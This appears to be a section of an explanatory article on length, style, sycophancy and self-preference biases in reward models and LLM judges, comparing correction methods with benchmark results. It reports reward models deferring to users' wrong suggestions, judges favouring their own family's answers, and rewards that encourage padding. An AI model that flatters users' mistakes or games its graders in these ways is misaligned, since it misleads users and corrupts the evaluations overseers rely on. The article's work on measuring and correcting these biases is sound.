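The paper also retested a 2025 method by Huang and colleagues, which uses locally weighted regression to estimate the usual reward at each length and subtracts it. Across all AlpacaEval answers, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But a system that picks the best of 64 answers compares only answers to the same prompt, and within prompts, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers. Three of those four had a stronger length bias than before the correction. When one of them picked answers to grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

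### Separating style from content

Some developers train the reward model to separate length from quality. ODIN, a 2024 method by Chen and colleagues, trains one output to follow length and another to be unrelated to it, then uses only the second. This goes wrong if better answers tend to be longer, because an accurate score would then correlate with length. Fein and colleagues cite a finding that such methods often overcorrect, which worsens downstream results.

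Other methods edit a finished reward model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* looks for neurons whose activity follows one of five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words shared with the prompt. During scoring, it sets these neurons, which make up less than 2% of the total, to their median values. The table compares it with two length corrections on RM-Bench, where the right answer has the more elaborate style in easy comparisons and the plainer style in hard ones. GRM and FsfairX are small reward models.

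| Correction | GRM, easy | GRM, hard | GRM, overall | FsfairX, easy | FsfairX, hard | FsfairX, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Locally weighted regression | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Neuron edit | 86.2% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

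Locally weighted regression reversed FsfairX's bias instead of removing it, gaining 30 points on hard comparisons and losing 29 on easy ones. The neuron edit avoided this trade-off mainly because it changed little.

The researchers also used the corrected versions of GRM to label training data for Llama 3 8B. The neuron edit raised the trained model's AlpacaEval win rate from 47.5% to 50.1%, while the length penalty lowered it to 40.2%. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, the length penalty raised the win rate from 37.5% to 44.5%, and the neuron edit raised it to 41.9%. Which correction looks better therefore depends on whether the extra length was useful.

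### When a correction raises the length correlation

Fein and colleagues edit a direction in the reward model's internal activity instead of individual neurons. They averaged the activity for wordy correct answers and for concise correct answers to the same mathematics questions, and took the difference as a length direction, p. When the reward model scores a new answer with internal activity h, they remove the part of h that lies along p:

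h′ = h − (p · h) p

The table shows the effect on two reward models. The first two columns of results come from mathematics questions, and the last from RewardBench 2, a general benchmark.

| Reward model | Concise right answer beats wrong answer | Wordy right answer beats wrong answer | Correlation between length and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% | 0.611 → 0.067 |
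| AllenAI's Llama 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% | 0.369 → 0.441 |

The edit removed most of DeBERTa's preference for length, and with it the model's apparent ability to recognise wordy correct answers. In the Llama model, the correlation between score and length rose. Fein and colleagues interpret this rise as easing an overcorrection, because the Llama model had been penalising long correct answers and the edit mainly raised the scores of answers over 2,000 characters. The mathematics results support this interpretation and show that a model can judge answers better even when its scores correlate more with length.

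Results beyond mathematics were less favourable for the Llama model. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 79.8% to 77.9%, which is within the five-point loss that Fein and colleagues had decided to accept, though that margin is wide. They also used the original and edited versions to pick the best of 64 answers to AlpacaEval prompts, this time with a length direction built from AlpacaEval answers. The edited version's picks won only 46.2% of length-controlled comparisons, although the same method helped the other four reward models.

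Some preferences are too closely tied to useful information for this kind of edit. Fein and colleagues tried to stop reward models from agreeing with users' mistakes. On one set of questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B abandoned a correct answer for a user's wrong suggestion 36.5% of the time before the edit and 16.0% after it. But when the reward model was wrong and the user was right, it accepted the user's suggestion 57.0% of the time before the edit and only 16.8% after it.

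Reward models' sensitivity to particular models' writing styles, described earlier, is closer to typicality. To measure it, Fein and colleagues calculated how much more predictable each answer was to one language model than to a panel of others. All five reward models tended to score answers higher when they were unusually predictable to Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. For other language models, the correlations were often near zero or negative. Because this preference is mixed up with content and varies with the prompt, Fein and colleagues argue that a simple linear edit can't remove it.

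### Choosing what to correct

*BiasReducer* selects from a set of edits for features such as length, confidence and sycophancy for each new dataset. It changes only the final layer, which turns the reward model's internal activity into a score. Across five reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 8.3 points on the hard part of RM-Bench, 18.0 on Arena comparisons where style conflicts with people's preferences, and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench, a test of several biases.

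Tests made up of cases where style misleads can make a correction look better than it is. On the Arena comparisons, one reward model's accuracy rose from 20.3% to 56.1%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the model could have made most of that gain by no longer following style, without getting any better at recognising good answers. Locally weighted regression also did very well on hard comparisons, but it became less accurate on easy ones.

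*BiasReducer* has some protection against this. It limits how much accuracy each edit may lose on ordinary comparisons, and it tests the edited rewards downstream, where they led to less padding and sycophancy at similar quality, according to a Claude judge. But the method picks its edits by how strongly features influence the scores, without information about which answers are better. If length strongly influences the scores because longer answers in that dataset are more complete, the method may remove a useful signal.

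### Teaching a judge when likelihood misleads

Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to correct judges directly for predictability. Their judges rated sentences that computer systems had written from database facts. The researchers subtracted the human score from the judge's score for each sentence, then calculated the rank correlation between these differences and the sentences' log-probabilities. A positive correlation means the judge overrates likely sentences relative to human raters.

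They normally gave the judge eight random human-scored examples. To correct the bias, they instead gave it eight human-scored examples where it had most clearly overrated likely text or underrated unlikely text.

| Judge and criterion | Likelihood bias | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, all criteria | 0.38 → 0.32 | 0.48 → 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5, fluency | 0.26 → 0.29 | 0.41 → 0.55 |
| Llama 2 13B, all criteria | 0.17 → 0.02 | 0.40 → 0.46 |
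| Llama 2 13B, relevance | 0.28 → 0.15 | 0.25 → 0.23 |

Lower bias and higher accuracy didn't always occur together. GPT-3.5 became much better at judging fluency even though its measured bias rose slightly, and Llama 2 became less biased when judging relevance without becoming more accurate.

For both judges, the original bias was smaller for fluency than for relevance. Ohi and colleagues suggest that likelihood is more closely related to fluency, so relying on it does less harm there. Subtracting log-probability from a judge's score would discard this information about fluency. Examples with human scores are a more promising correction because they can show the judge where likelihood is misleading, but someone has to supply those scores.

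The bias measure can also make even a perfect judge appear biased if likely sentences really are better and the human scores are noisy. The likelihoods for GPT-3.5 came from Llama 2 because OpenAI didn't provide them, and both judges are now old.

### Panels still share mistakes

If judges favour their own model family, a panel drawn from several families should dilute the effect. Awuni and colleagues found that the choice of panel changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a panel balanced across their four families. But even a balanced panel can't cancel a preference that all its members share.

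A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that a panel of k judges is worth, if any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes the panel equivalent to only 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to 1/0.391, about 2.6 independent judges.

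*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors. A unanimous vote from such a panel is therefore much weaker evidence than one from ten independent judges. If all the judges overrate the same familiar answer, adding more like them makes the result look more certain without correcting it.

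### Scoring one quality at a time

A rubric gives a judge separate qualities to consider before it chooses a winner. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* that using rubrics reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5%. They measured self-preference as how much more often a judge picked its own answer than expected when the two answers were of roughly equal quality. The expected rate came from comparisons that didn't include the judge's answers.

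GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated every answer on a ten-point scale, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. But the two models' scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.54 points, and any preference they shared would also affect which answers counted as equal. Human experts agreed with the equal-or-unequal labels on 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases, which gives the labels some support.

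A judge that shows less self-preference between equally good answers hasn't necessarily become better at recognising the stronger answer when quality differs. Rubrics can also favour longer answers, as the earlier experiment with checklists showed.

### Checking the work itself

Some answers can be checked for correctness, so nobody needs to judge how good they look. One example is the July 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how it scales volumes near each point. The conjecture is that any such map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere can be undone by another polynomial map.

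The mathematician Levent Alpöge found the counterexample with Anthropic's model Fable and announced it in what Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes as a very casual post on X. It is a map in three dimensions whose determinant is −2 everywhere, and it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). No map can undo this, because it would have to send one point back to three. Part of the check needs only arithmetic. The last coordinate of the result is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, which should be 0 at all three points:

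| Point (x, y, z) | Last coordinate |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | 0 − 0 − 0 = 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −2 − 4.5 + 6.5 = 0 |

The mathematician Terence Tao called this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), but considered the map highly unlikely to be found by brute force. For a map of this degree, 1,329 coefficients in the determinant have to vanish, but the three polynomials that make up the map have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each.

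Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map with Isabelle, a program that verifies every step of a proof. Neither the tone of the post nor the unfamiliarity of the formula could affect the result. A model's sense of what looks promising may still guide the search for such an answer, but the check does not depend on it.

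This is an unusually favourable case, because one short example disproves a general claim. Other checks have more gaps. A program can pass all its tests and still fail on an untested case. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Real outcomes, such as experimental results, can take a long time to arrive and may depend on luck. Correctness checks also don't reward variety, so a model can pass every time while giving everyone the same solution.

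### Where people still have to judge

There is no such check for whether a story is moving, an explanation is clear or advice suits the person who asked. Parts of the work may still be checkable. For example, a program can test the calculations in a research proposal, but not whether the question is worth a year of work.

Experts can judge whether an unusual choice serves its purpose. In the AlpacaEval example, a pharmacist could tell whether the longer answers contained important warnings or just padding. Experts wouldn't need to read every answer. With 100 independent expert comparisons, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, enough to tell a deserved win rate of 70% from one of 50%. Reliably detecting a bias as small as the 6.7-point family effect would take about 500 comparisons. The experts should not know who wrote each answer, and the sample should include enough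 unusual answers to show whether a correction treats them fairly.

Expert ratings can't settle every case, since experts often disagree, as they did about the research proposals in *TASTE*. More raters can average out individual mistakes, but not a preference that a whole field shares. If experts reject an unfamiliar idea that would have worked, a judge calibrated to their ratings will learn to reject it too. In research, trying some of the ideas that experts rated poorly could reveal such mistakes, but a story may have no later result to compare with their opinion.
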